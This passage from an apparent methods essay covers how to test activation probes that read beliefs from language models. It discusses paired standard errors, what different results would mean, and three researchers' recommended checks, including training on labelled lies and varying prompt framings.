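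Writing more stories for the same templates barely reduces the standard error. With a correlation of 0.2, doubling the stories per template reduces it only from 4.4 to 4.2 points, while doubling the number of templates reduces it to 3.1. The p-value of 0.001 shows that the probe beats guessing on these 20 templates, but gives little indication of how it would do on others.

Comparisons between wordings are more precise because the stories are the same. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 77.5% when the prompt mentions the weather, with 25 stories changing from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Treating the two accuracies as separate samples gives the difference a standard error of 2.9 points. Miller recommends working with the difference on each item instead, which gives

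√((0.1 − 0.025²) / 400) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points, where 0.1 is the share of stories whose result changed. (Both figures still need the correction for templates.)

### What different results would mean

The researcher should write down what counts as success before she sees any scores. Yen decided in advance that the probe had to beat the random directions in at least half the layers. It didn't, and Yen reported that the claim had failed. For the Omar study, a reasonable requirement is that the whole confidence interval lies above the stronger text floor and that accuracy is above 50% on the 100 hardest stories.

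| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Probe 85%, text classifier 85% | The wording could account for the whole score. |
| 95% with a random split, 55% on new templates | The probe learned details of its training templates. |
| Near 100% when the sentence about the character comes last, near 50% otherwise | The probe follows the last place mentioned. |
| A probe trained only on true beliefs scores near 0% on false ones | The probe reads what is true in the story. |
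| The average over many shuffles is well above 50% | Test data leaked into the training or the choice of layer. |
| High AUROC, but within the range of random directions | The two groups of activations differ along many directions, so the trained one isn't special. |
| Stable frozen probe, unstable refitted probes | Several directions fit the training stories, and retraining picks different ones. |
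| Stable refitted probes, unstable frozen probe | The information is there with every wording, but its direction changes. |
| Both kinds of probe fail on one wording | The information is harder to read at that token, or the model has lost track of the story. |
| Every check passed, but steering has no effect | The activations carry the belief, but there is no evidence that the model uses this direction. |

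### Three sets of published advice

Farquhar and colleagues, Jayabahu and Noël each recommend checks for a different problem:

| | Farquhar and colleagues | Jayabahu | Noël |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The probe finds another prominent property | Truth and another label agree in training | The score depends on the framing |
| Main check | Add an irrelevant property and test whether the probe predicts it | Train on cases where the labels differ, and compare frozen with refitted probes | Use many framings and report every score |
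| Main cost | Extra prompts and many probes | Labelled examples of lies | Writing the framings |

The easiest check is the "Banana" and "Shed" test from Farquhar and colleagues, which the researcher in the Omar study could repeat, although it matters mainly for methods that don't use labels. Farquhar and colleagues also compared each method with a probe that has random weights, as a floor, and with logistic regression trained on the right answers, as a ceiling. They used one prompt template per dataset for most experiments because using several hadn't systematically improved accuracy. Noël would object that several templates are needed to measure how much the result varies, whether or not they improve accuracy.

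Jayabahu's main recommendation is the most demanding, because it requires lies with known labels. For characters' beliefs, training on cases where the labels differ takes almost no extra work, because the researcher writes the stories and can make half of the beliefs false. He also recommends changing which output symbol stands for which answer, and reporting the uncertainty of every score. He could not report the uncertainty of his own main results because he hadn't kept the exact numbers of test examples.

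Noël is the only one of the three to calculate how many prompts a study needs. He aims for a generalizability coefficient of 0.80, the conventional standard for ranking models reliably. About nine framing pairs are enough if models differ as much as published scores suggest, and ten are enough for the OLMo-2 series. When he treats the test and deployment framings as separate choices, the number of test framings needed rises to 56. No number is enough for the Qwen2.5 models, because the differences he measured between them are too small. I would treat nine or ten as a sensible minimum for comparing models, but not as an established figure, since it rests on a few models and on framings that one person wrote. It also doesn't carry over directly to the Omar study, which examines a single model, though ten wordings give an idea of the range there.

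Testing a probe on more framings takes little compute. Noël's main experiments, which covered ten small models and 36 framing pairs, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

These checks can't replace one another. A probe that always reads the answer the model is supposed to give could score the same across all of Noël's framings and still fail on Jayabahu's rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals could do well with one wording and badly with another.

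### Working without the weights

Outside researchers can't run most of these checks on models that companies offer only through an interface. Without the weights they can't record activations, so they can't train a probe, compare it with random directions, test frozen and refitted versions, or steer the model. They can still balance the stories, measure how the model's answers change with sentence order and wording, and run the text-only classifier, which doesn't need a language model. Steele and colleagues were limited to these checks with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.

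Publishing the activations would remove part of this obstacle. Anyone could then repeat the tests that use shuffles, random directions and refitting, but testing new prompts or steering the model would still require running it. Noël could re-examine the work of Chaudhary and colleagues and of Manek because both had released files such as direction vectors or scores for each layer. Jayabahu has released code and summary results but no activations or probe weights, so checking his probes requires running the models again.
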